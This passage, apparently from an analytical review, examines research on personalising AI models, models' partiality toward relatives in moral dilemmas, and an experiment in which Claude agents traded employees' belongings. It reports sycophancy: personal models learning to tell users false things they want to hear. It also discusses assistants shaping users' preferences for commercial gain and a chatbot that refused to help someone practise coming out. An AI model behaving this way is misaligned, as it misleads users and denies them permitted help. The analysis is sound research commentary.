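The original method did no better than a pooled model in Kim and Kim's test with four types of user. The encoder gave everyone the same z at every setting they tried. They think this happened partly because the reward model could predict many choices from the answers alone, so it learned not to use z. A developer who didn't check for this could believe that a chatbot was adapting to each user when it was giving everyone the majority's answers.

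To fix the method, Kim and Kim paired each user with an imaginary user who had made the opposite choice every time. They then trained the encoder to give the two users mirror-image values of z, which it cannot do if it gives everyone the same value.

Even the repaired version gained only one point with two types of user, far less than the 25 points in the original test. The choice of pairs may explain much of the gap. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all their simulated users agreed, so a pooled model could do little better than guess. A personal model can only improve on a pooled one where people disagree, so testing only on disagreements overstates the gain to expect in ordinary use.

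### Shared meanings and personal weights

The hidden variable is also hard to interpret, because its numbers have no labels. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more transparent method. It first learns what each value means in a particular setting, assuming that this meaning is the same for everyone. It then learns how much weight each person gives to each value.

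Their example is a choice between two routes. The short one goes through a congested city centre, and the longer one takes the motorway and uses less fuel. Each route has a score for efficiency and a score for sustainability, and higher is better:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 | Total with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
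| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, although it is the less efficient route. One who gives efficiency three times the weight drives through the centre. The choice changes when the ratio of the two weights is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. The weights depend on the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them without changing anyone's choice.

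The method needs a list of the relevant values, experts' comparisons of options on each value separately, and examples of each person's choices. It also assumes that people choose consistently and that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Neither test can show how much better the method would predict real people's choices than a pooled model would.

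The assumption of shared meanings is reasonable for fuel consumption but causes problems for attachment. Suppose "sentimental value" were on the list and an expert had to score Ana's father's coat for it. The coat has great sentimental value for Ana and none for a stranger. The method gives each object the same score for a value no matter who is choosing, so no score would be right for both. Personal weights cannot correct this, because a stranger may care about sentimental value as much as Ana does but feel it for a different coat. The designer could instead score the outcome "Ana keeps her father's coat", but the data would then have to record who Ana's father was.

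### Groups that agree among themselves

People may mean different things by the same value even when no attachment is involved. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) allows for people to disagree about how well an option serves a value (a rating) and how much that value matters (a weight). Its method forms groups whose members can accept a common set of ratings and weights. Each person has a program that holds their own ratings and weights and a tolerance, the furthest they would let the group's numbers depart from theirs.

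1. Two programs connect if their numbers differ by less than the smaller of their two tolerances.
2. Each program moves its numbers slightly towards those of its neighbours and slightly back towards its owner's original ones.
3. Programs drop neighbours whose numbers are now too different and connect to others that have come close enough.
4. They repeat this until everyone in each connected group has the same numbers.

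In one of their examples, friends are deciding how to travel. One friend rates a private car 7 out of 7 for safety, but gives safety a weight of only 0.2. Another rates it 3, because he thinks he drives badly, and gives safety a weight of 0.6. The formula for how much a friend dislikes a change in his rating is

(change / (1 − weight))²

If these two formed a group, their combined dislike would be smallest at a rating of 3.8, well below the midpoint of 5. The friend who cares more about safety has more influence on the result, which seems right. But each person's weights add up to 1, so people with many needs are at the same disadvantage as heirs who have to spread their points.

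Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 people who had taken part in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy in 2020. Earlier researchers had estimated each participant's values from their ratings of six policies and the reasons they gave. The number of groups depended on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 45 |
| Second smallest | 8 |
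| Second largest | 3 |
| Largest | 1 |

With eight groups, one group ranked the policy of making the area a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country first, and another ranked it last. A single agreement would have hidden this difference. The researchers also grouped 36 countries by their attitudes to religion, divorce and same-sex parents. At a medium tolerance, one group contained most of Eastern Europe, Italy and Portugal, and the other contained mainly Western European countries.

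The groups' numbers fitted their members better than a single agreement did, but splitting people up tends to improve the fit anyway, because fit is measured by closeness to each person's original numbers. With 876 groups of one, it would be perfect. The researchers set the tolerances based on how much the participants differed, without asking anyone what they would accept. The municipality would still have to choose one energy policy unless it could adopt different ones in different districts.

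### What happens with real conversations

For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 conversations between 50 real people and chatbots. They tested each step of a common personalisation method, in which a language model lists facts about a user, picks those relevant to a new question, and uses them in its answer. Three hired annotators judged the results.

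The model made mistakes in a further 22 per cent of the facts when it drew them from real conversations instead of invented ones. Most often, it generalised too far. It concluded that someone was learning French from a single translation request, and that someone had five years of marketing experience from a cover letter for a fictional applicant. In a small trial, checking the facts with a small model trained on the annotators' judgements and then revising them raised the share that were acceptable from 58 per cent to over 90 per cent, so this problem looks fixable.

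Models also used too many of the facts. Each annotator judged that about 20 per cent of the facts should affect the answer to a given question, while the models selected 40 to 60 per cent. One small model selected the fact that a user was creative as relevant to explaining a basic definition.

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the facts that most annotators considered relevant. The annotators still judged 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved very slightly on average, while those from some open models got worse. Language models that judged the same answers rated personalisation higher than people did, and several rewarded answers simply for mentioning something about the user. An experiment that relies on such judges will therefore overstate the benefit of personalisation.

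These results give the sceptic some support, but the annotators were not the users. Ana might value an answer that a stranger finds no better than a generic one. The questions came from a separate collection, so the users had never asked them. Zhang and colleagues also identified users by internet address, so a family sharing one connection could count as a single person.

Separate models have also brought small gains in predicting raters' own choices. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) compared one model for 21 workers with separate models for two groups of them. The pooled model predicted 52.1 per cent of choices correctly, and the group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right, so none of these models had learned much about the workers' preferences.

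### Tastes, attachments and needs

The data behind these methods mostly concern style, interests and broad values. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a language model to summarise a user's history as stable preferences, interests and stylistic tendencies. Poddar and colleagues simulated users who ranked kinds of pet, such as dogs and cats, which is very different from loving one particular dog. The energy consultation covered values such as cost-effectiveness and cooperation. None of these datasets systematically records whom a person loves, which objects matter to them because of someone else, or what would happen to them without help.

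Zhang and colleagues looked for facts about users that are stable, long-term and independent of context, such as being a Java developer or preferring bullet points. This definition makes many needs hard to include, because they have none of these properties. Ben has no coat this winter, but he might have one by spring. A system that keeps only his lasting traits could record his preference for bullet points but omit his need for a coat.

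Attachments last, and people mention them to chatbots, so a system could record that Ana treasures her father's coat. It would then have to determine when this is relevant. It matters a lot if she asks what to do with old clothes, but she may not want to hear about her father when she asks how to remove a stain from a jacket. Models that already use two or three times as many facts as people think they should are likely to get this wrong.

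Such records would also be far more intimate than a preference for short answers. Gârbacea warns that systems can infer health, political views and sexual orientation even from preferences that look harmless. A system that served people's attachments and needs well would have to collect much of this information deliberately, and the people with the most urgent needs may be harmed most if it leaked.

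### Too little data about each person

Even if a model left out personal attachments, few people would want to answer hundreds of questions before using a chatbot. Gârbacea replies that new methods need only a few examples per person and that developers can store each user's adjustments as a small addition to a shared model. One system she cites keeps thousands of these additions available on a single graphics processor. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing the most informative questions halved the number of questions a simulated robot had to ask.

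People also answer inconsistently, but this seems manageable. The hidden-variable method still beat a pooled model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the simulated users' answers, and the people who repeatedly judged pairs of kidney patients kept to their usual answers most of the time, even on hard pairs. A more serious difficulty is that real people, unlike the simulated users, don't come from two or four known types. The less a user resembles the people in the training data, the more questions the system will have to ask, so people with unusual lives may have to answer the most questions before they get a suitable answer.

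### Flattery

A model that learns from a person's choices can learn to tell that person what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Pooled models do this too, especially when users reveal their beliefs in a question, but personal models can make it worse.

Suppose half of all users believe a false claim, and every user values accuracy at 0.5 points and agreement with their own view at 1 point. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people who believe the claim choose the false answer 62 per cent of the time, and the others choose the accurate answer 82 per cent of the time. Overall, the accurate answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so a pooled model favours it. In the pooled data, the two groups' preferences for their own view largely cancel out. A personal model for someone who believes the claim learns only from that person's choices, so it favours the false answer.

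Gârbacea replies that accuracy should be the same for everyone, whatever they prefer. She would also require systems to show people a range of views, and she points out that many users don't want to see only views they already share. This is a good answer for claims that someone can check, but it helps less if Ana asks whether she was selfish to keep the coat. No fact settles that question, and if Ana has always picked sympathetic answers, her personal model will predict that she wants another one.

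### Systems that change what they learn

The answers Ana gets may change her preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants to goals, identities and lasting values. These layers can conflict, and they change with age, circumstances and experience. People also form preferences by choosing. After a difficult choice, for example, they often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less.

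A system that serves preferences can therefore strengthen them. Suppose Ben prefers one kind of news 55 per cent of the time, and his assistant shows him nothing else. If his taste moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards that news each month, then after a year he prefers it

1 − 0.45 × 0.9¹² ≈ 87 per cent of the time.

The rate is made up, but the problem is general. The assistant's predictions improve each month, which looks like successful learning, but the assistant caused much of the preference it now predicts. To test for this effect, researchers could give similar people a generic assistant and check whether their tastes changed as much.

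Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should try to control how AI systems influence people's preferences, instead of only satisfying existing ones. They want any changes to be ones people would endorse on reflection. Gârbacea agrees that a system could gradually shift users' preferences in a commercially or politically useful direction, or lock people into their present values by making these too comfortable. But she thinks developers should respond to unstable preferences with better models rather than less personalisation. A system could treat a preferred writing style as lasting and a wish for a quick answer as temporary. Users should also be able to inspect, correct and delete what it has learned.

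Pooled models also influence people. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. A developer that refused to personalise its model would therefore still influence people's preferences, but a pooled model at least pushes everyone in a similar direction, which makes its influence easier for outsiders to notice.

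People can also become attached to a personal assistant. Kanwal and Tran mention people who depend emotionally on AI therapists and romantic partners. If Ben came to depend on his assistant like this, it would record that he had a strong preference for talking with it more. That preference would be real, but the company that profits from the conversations would have helped to create it.

### People who are not the user

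A personal model learns what its user values, so it counts other people only as far as the user cares about them. Ana's model would give Ben some weight because she loves him, but it would give none to their neighbour Dan if she had never thought about him. This does little harm while the model only chooses between long and short answers, but it matters much more when the model helps Ana get something that somebody else needs.

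Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues answered this kind of worry in 2023 with a proposal for personalisation within bounds. Under their scheme, governments would set the outermost limits, companies could add their own, and users could adapt whatever remained. Gârbacea also defends limits, and sorts behaviour by its effects:

| How far to personalise | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mainly on the user |
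| With safeguards | Value-laden topics, emotionally charged situations, vulnerable users | Adapting to the user could reinforce harmful patterns |
| Not at all | Accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms third parties | The effects reach other people, or the user's safety is at stake |

Under the last row, Ana's assistant couldn't tell her aunt that Ben doesn't want the coat. But suppose it wrote a moving and entirely truthful letter about what the coat means to Ana, and left out that Ben has none. Gârbacea would let users adapt tone and emphasis freely, yet in this letter they could result in Ben going without a coat. The kind of behaviour is therefore a poor guide to who is affected, and an assistant would have to consider the likely effects of each letter.

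Some needs also belong in the middle row, where the safeguards could get in the way. A PRISM participant described a refusal to help someone practise coming out, an emotionally charged situation in which the user may have been vulnerable. A personal model that had information about the circumstances could identify why the practice was useful. But it might only be allowed to use that information if the people who set the limits had thought of such a case. Gârbacea wants them to set the limits through open deliberation and to let others contest the result, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. The limits would apply to everybody, so people who disagree about guardrails would still have to combine their views somehow.

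## Family and strangers in the judgements of language models

A language model may treat a brother and a stranger differently even if nobody has trained it on a particular user. Researchers have begun to test this, but predicting partiality, respecting it when advising someone and acting on it are separate behaviours, and a good system might do one without the others.

Suppose Ben has claimed 200 dollars of false expenses for a work trip, and Ana finds the receipts:

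| What the system does | Who asks | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts partiality | A researcher who wants to know whether sisters report such things | Usually not |
| Respects partiality in advice | Ana, who wants to know what to do | Talk to Ben first and get him to repay the money |
| Acts itself | Ben's employer, whose system checks expense claims | Flag the claim, as it would anyone else's |

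These answers are compatible because the first is a claim about how people behave, while the second takes account of Ana's duties to her brother. The employer's system has no family tie to Ben and doesn't act for Ana, so her reasons for going easy on him don't apply to it. Ana's own assistant would be acting for her, so if it found the receipts while sorting her papers, there would be a good case for telling her and letting her decide.

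### Reporting a relative's crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. In each prompt, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that leaves fractures, and the frauds range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000.

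Each prompt ended with one of three questions, and the model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The three questions, four levels of severity and four levels of closeness made 48 combinations. The researchers wrote 27 versions of each, using three crimes, three descriptions of each level of severity and three phrasings of each relationship, for a total of 1,296 prompts.

| Question | How often models answered "yes" | Effect of closeness |
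|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Over 90% on average | Small |
| Do people report it? | About 50% on average | Large |
| Do you report it? | Over 90% on average | Small |

For all three questions, models favoured reporting more often when the crime was more serious and less often when the offender was closer to the witness. In one prompt, the witness's best friend had pried open the doors of a house and was clearing out the valuables. According to o3-mini, it was right to report him because personal relationships should not outweigh responsibility, but loyalty would stop people from doing so.

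The researchers see an inconsistency, because the models predict that people will be loyal but give loyalty little weight in their own decisions. However, the wording of the third question makes this less worrying. The prompt describes the offender as "their sibling", meaning the witness's, and then asks whether "you" report the crime. The model has no tie to the offender, so it is in the position of the employer's system, not Ana's. We would normally want an outsider to be impartial.

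The researchers worry that models will give advice that feels detached from how people reason. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of the questions asked for advice.

It also does not establish how accurate the predictions are. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' answers ranked those cases in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.94. But the annotators judged whether someone *should* report each crime, not whether people do, and all four agreed on only 61 per cent of the cases. Earlier research on bystanders does support the general pattern that people report strangers more often than relatives.

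The researchers also counted moral words in the models' reasons, using a dictionary that assigns words to values such as fairness and loyalty. The share of loyalty words rose as the relationship with the offender became closer, especially when models were predicting what people would do. This count is crude because the dictionary lists "family" as a loyalty word and "theft" as a fairness word, so a model could raise either score just by restating the situation. A second method, which classified whole passages, gave similar results, but it may also have reacted to such words.

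Training may explain part of the gap between prediction and decision. The researchers compared four versions of an open model, OLMo, each trained differently to follow instructions or reason. Two versions predicted that people report crimes 11 and 13 per cent of the time, but chose to report them 53 and 61 per cent of the time. A third predicted more reporting than it judged right. All four had further training after learning to predict text, so the comparison cannot show whether that training created the gap. Pooling raters' choices could contribute to the gap if most raters prefer answers that uphold the rules.

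### Breaking a rule to help one's family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) examined a different kind of loyalty in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. In their dilemmas, someone can help others by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In the relational version, the hostages are "your family".

They tested 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek on 302 dilemmas, of which 178 had a relational version. Some also had a version that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described the victims' suffering vividly. Each model answered every version 60 times, with three wordings of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions. The main measure was

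Shift = probability of breaking the rule in the changed version − probability in the original

For instance, if a model chose to kill the gang's leader in 12 of 60 answers (20%) when the hostages were strangers and in 18 of 60 (30%) when they were "your family", the shift would be 10 percentage points.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so they could not compare the stranger and the relative directly. People chose to break the rule 57 per cent of the time in the original versions and 69 per cent of the time when it would help someone close to them. The table compares their shifts with the models':

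| Change to the dilemma | Shift in people, with 95% interval | Effect size in people (Cohen's d) | Average shift in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person helped is a relative or friend | 12.2 points (5 to 19) | 0.76 | 5.3 points |
| The suffering is vivid | 10.5 points (4 to 18) | 0.69 | 6.4 points |
| The benefits are explicit | 8.3 points (4 to 13) | 0.78 | 10.5 points |

Cohen's d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across dilemmas. The last column combines the published averages for 15 open and seven closed models, weighted by the number of models. The model figures cover 108 dilemmas that had all three changes, while the human figures cover 20, so small differences between the columns mean little.

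Relationships had the largest average effect on people and the smallest on models. But the human intervals overlap too much for us to be confident about the order of the three effects. Sauter and Schirmer also told participants to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured relationships over explicit calculations of benefit. Most participants were under 35 and had a European cultural background. There is stronger evidence that relationships matter to people at all. In an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and dilemmas, a close relationship roughly doubled the odds of breaking the rule.

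Models also varied widely. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters shifted by 3.1 points on average when the person helped was a relative or friend. The two largest models of known size, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, shifted by 10.7 points, nearly as much as people did. GPT-5.1 shifted by 4.7 points, or 3.3 when it reasoned before answering.

A model whose average shift matches people's may still favour relatives in different situations than people do. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, more than any other model, but the correlation between its relational shifts and theirs was only 0.28. With 20 dilemmas, chance could easily produce a correlation below about 0.45. Only one of the 22 models exceeded that, and about one might do so by chance.

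People were especially willing to break a rule when a relationship gave them a responsibility to care for someone, such as when a parent needed help that was against the law. Many models gave these relationships less weight than people did. Some came closer to people's judgements when the duty of care was obvious, such as when a sibling needed to go into rehabilitation.

Sauter and Schirmer showed that developers could adjust this sensitivity. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it read the original and relational versions of each dilemma, then averaged the differences between the two. Adding this average to the model's activity made it favour relatives more, and subtracting it could remove the effect. The adjustment lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal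 assistant more. Such tuning would suit a system with a single role, but the same model often serves both purposes.

### Comparing the two experiments

Close relationships made models less inclined to follow the rule in both experiments, but clearly changed the models' own decisions only in the second. In the first, the models nearly always chose to report crimes, whoever the offender was.

One reason may be that the first experiment used crimes with a fairly obvious right answer. If a model reports 98 per cent of strangers, a modest preference for relatives will barely show. The second experiment used ambiguous dilemmas, in which a small preference could change the answer. The meaning of loyalty also differed, since in the first experiment it protected an offender from the consequences of a crime, while in the second it often protected someone from harm.

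The second experiment also described the relative as the model's own, using "your family" instead of "their sibling". Researchers could test how much this matters by giving models the same crimes with "your brother" and with "the witness's brother". They could then add a prompt in which the witness asks for advice, because neither experiment shows whether a model that would report Ben itself would also tell Ana to report him.

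### Earlier tests of impartial concern

Before these experiments, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, asked 15 models from 2023 and 2024 to rate moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They adapted the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which psychologists use to measure two attitudes separately. Impartial beneficence is support for helping people in general, even at a cost to oneself. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people to help more. Some of the average scores were:

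| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. Of the 14 models that answered consistently, ten scored significantly higher than people on impartial beneficence, two scored about the same and two scored lower. But the larger models scored closer to people, so the result is weak evidence that capable models are more impartial than people. The human scores came from 282 mostly well-educated participants, although more than 15,000 people in Latin America gave similar answers.

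The scale also does not measure indifference to family ties. One of its statements is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could help others a great deal. Someone could agree with this and still spend the rest of her money on her brother.

Marraffini and colleagues added 90 statements, some of which address partiality more directly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one that praises large donations even if the donor's family has to give up modest comforts. Another says that people allocating aid should value distant strangers as much as their neighbours. Marraffini and colleagues had no human answers to these statements, so their study could not show whether models agreed with them more than people do. The newer paper tests whether signs of similarity lead models to cooperate, and uses the statements to measure how similar two models' moral views are.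 If such signs do have this effect, models might be partial to other models like themselves.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) used the Oxford scale to compare models answering alone with models that had discussed a question together. Groups generally made more utilitarian judgements, though the changes differed between models. A score from one model answering alone may therefore be a poor guide to a system in which several models confer.

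### Whether family should count for more

If people are wrong to favour their families, a model that does so less is an improvement. William Godwin made the classic case against partiality in 1793. He imagined a fire that traps a chambermaid and Archbishop Fénelon, whose writing will benefit thousands of people, and a rescuer who can save only one of them. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's wife or mother, because that relationship did not make her life more valuable.

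Godwin's example combines the claim that we should save whoever will do the most good with the claim that our relationships should not affect the choice. Someone could reject the first claim and still be impartial, perhaps by tossing a coin between the mother and the archbishop. Many people would find this almost as objectionable as saving the archbishop.

The appeal of impartiality is clearer from the point of view of someone like Dan, who has no family. His life matters as much as Ben's, but if rescuers always put relatives first, he would always come last. Impartial morality can still allow some favouritism, since parents usually know what their children need and children do better when particular adults are responsible for them. Godwin later gave family affection a larger place. But this defence justifies favouring one's family only when doing so is better for everyone overall, which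 may not be true in a fire.

Bernard Williams objected to the idea that such choices need an impartial justification. He discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who thinks that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in situations like this. Williams argued that the man has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

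Defenders of impartial morality can reply that a principle may justify the rescue even if the husband never thinks of it. But Williams also thought that people need deep attachments to have a reason to go on living, and so to care about morality. It may therefore be too much to require them to set these attachments aside whenever doing so would increase the total good.

An AI system has no wife, unlike the man in Williams's example, so it does not show a lack of love by considering whether an act is permissible. We would even want an adviser to consider such questions. Williams's point is more relevant to how the adviser talks. If Ana asks how to get to the hospital where her brother Ben has just had an operation, she doesn't need the adviser to explain why she is allowed to visit him.

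Philosophers such as Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny have defended a third view, that relationships themselves give people reasons. On this view, Ana has a reason to help Ben because she is his sister. The reason does not depend entirely on how she feels, so she would still have it even if she were furious with him. It also does not depend on her help producing the best total result.

One objection is that this gives more help to people who already benefit from close relationships. The double-counting example showed how badly Dan could do if a machine added up everyone's affections. But a person can have special reasons to help her brother while public institutions remain impartial, so the objection is stronger against the machine than against Ana.

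Another objection is that relationships can encourage nepotism and covering up crimes. Defenders can answer that only valuable relationships give reasons, and that those reasons have limits. Being a man's sister is a good reason to feed him or sit with him in hospital, but a much weaker reason to hide a serious assault he committed. The whistleblowing experiment therefore tested loyalty where the case for it is often weakest.

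The relationship view seems to fit our ordinary judgements best. It also explains why a system can respect partiality without sharing it, since Ana's reason to help Ben is hers, not the system's.

### Which relationships an AI system could take on

A sister, a boss and a neighbour have different duties, and closeness alone doesn't explain the differences. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) distinguish four functions that relationships can serve. Most relationships combine several, and the norms of a relationship can also forbid a function, as they forbid sex between parents and children.

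| Function | What people expect | What an AI system could take on |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Help in response to need, without repayment | It can meet some needs without tiring, but is not moved by concern for the person |
| Transaction | A fair exchange of benefits | It can carry out an exchange, but the company behind it receives the payment |
| Hierarchy | Good leadership and appropriate obedience | It can follow instructions, but may lack legitimate authority because it cannot take moral responsibility |
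| Mating | Finding and keeping a sexual partner, perhaps to have children | It can simulate romance, but cannot feel attraction or have children |

Earp and colleagues present this as a description of people's expectations, which may be wrong. In their earlier research with American participants, these norms predicted moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. This suggests a weakness in the whistleblowing experiment, which grouped parents, siblings and children as "family". A mother who catches her young son stealing has authority over him and a duty to bring him up well, while his sister has much less of either. Expectations also vary between cultures. Neighbours in a farming village may help each other without keeping count, whereas those in a city apartment block may expect a favour in return.

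The right behaviour for an AI system similarly depends on its role. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot refuses to discuss his personal life. Refusing would be a serious fault in a chatbot that screens people for mental health problems, but could be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor. A model with a fixed level of sensitivity to relationships would therefore behave wrongly in some roles.

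People may also apply different norms to a machine than to a person in the same role. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two studies with a total of 2,658 participants, who rated how appropriate it was to divide money in various ways and to accept or reject an offer. They applied different standards to humans and to language models acting on people's behalf. For example, they thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a language model had made it. These were simple money games, so they don't show what people would expect of a machine that acted for a family.

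Care is the function most closely connected with need, which Earp and colleagues define as whatever someone requires for at least a minimal level of well-being. An AI system could remind Ben to take his medicine at any hour and never expect a favour in return. But Earp and colleagues assume that current systems have no feelings, so Ben could not care for the system in the same sense. Its loyalty to him would also be more like a good employee's than a sister's, since it can talk to many people at once and would not be choosing him over anyone else. A sister has limited time and gives up something else to spend an evening with Ben.

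Even that comparison leaves out the company that runs the system. Earp and colleagues compare the arrangement to parents who hire a nanny for their child. If the parents had to let her go, they would try to prepare the child for it. An AI provider usually has a financial interest in keeping users engaged, but no similar concern for their welfare. When an update to the companion app Replika stopped it from returning users' sexual advances, some users said they had suffered real harm. A provider could change how Ben's assistant treats him just as suddenly, even if he had come to rely on it as he would on a family member.

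## AI agents trading their owners' belongings

The company that runs an AI assistant and the people the assistant deals with on a user's behalf have their own interests. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let its language model, Claude, sell belongings they no longer wanted and buy things from their colleagues. Each person had a separate agent, so the agents only had to agree on deals, and nobody had to combine the employees' valuations.

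### How the market worked

The market ran for a week in December 2025:

1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind, and how their agent should bargain.
2. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone a budget of 100 dollars.
3. The agents took turns in random order on Slack, the company's messaging system. An agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.
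4. The agents never consulted their owners, even to approve a deal.
5. The owners filled in a survey, learned which deals were real, and exchanged the goods. Anthropic paid out the budgets as gift cards, adjusted for what each person had bought and sold.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't know which until they had finished the survey.

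In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. That is about $22 per deal and about five deals per person, counting both purchases and sales.

### Stronger and weaker models

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku, and they got better prices. Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers raised the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and settled for $35.

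Anthropic then used all 782 deals from the four markets to estimate how each side's model affected the price of the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If these effects add up, the price is $5.13 higher when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus, which is a large difference given that the median item cost $12. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

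Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 for Opus buyers. These averages are weaker evidence because the items differed. According to a blog post by dgallitelli that draws on the study's technical appendix, Haiku sellers got $18.84 on average from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers did. That result doesn't fit the estimates for identical items, so the averages probably depend partly on what each group traded.

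How people told their agents to bargain mattered much less than which model they had. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. To separate the two, Anthropic calculated how much of the available range each agent captured:

Share captured = (sale price − minimum price) / (asking price − minimum price)

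If a seller asks 60 dollars, would accept 30 and gets 45, the seller has captured half of the difference between the asking price and the lowest acceptable price. On this measure, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Anthropic acknowledges that this result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

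### What the owners noticed

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. However, an average near the middle of this scale doesn't show that people found each deal fair, because ratings of 2 and 6 also average 4.

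Participants also saw what they had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to the rankings, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 35 per cent of the time.

But 28 rankings are too few to show that people were indifferent. The split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even if two thirds of all owners preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would reach that split only about 38 per cent of the time.

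The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results may also have been right. Each person made about five deals, and a weaker agent did about 2.50 dollars worse per deal, so it cost its owner perhaps 13 dollars. Someone could reasonably accept that loss to get a book they had wanted for years. Some participants cared about more than the price. A participant named Mark told Claude that he wanted to help colleagues take up hobbies, and wanted them to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. It isn't obvious that getting another three dollars out of a colleague would have been better for him.

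### What the interviews missed

One man's Claude agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how closely Claude had matched his preferences, but a second one was probably of little use to him.

The interviews revealed even less about attachment, because people listed only things they were willing to part with. If Ana had taken part, she would not have listed her father's coat. An agent that learned about her from the list alone could not tell whether a missing item was precious, in daily use or forgotten. The market came closest to including something an owner loved when one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. A colleague's agent accepted, and the outing took place. The owner was happy to share the dog for a day, but we can't infer from this what price, if any, would have persuaded her to sell it.

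The experiment hardly tested need either. Everyone had the same 100 dollars, so nobody was in Ben's position, with only 40 dollars to bid against 300. The equal budgets made offers a better guide to how much people wanted things, but they also removed one of the main problems with using prices to decide who gets what. In an ordinary market, people with less money might also have weaker agents, and so pay more for the same goods.

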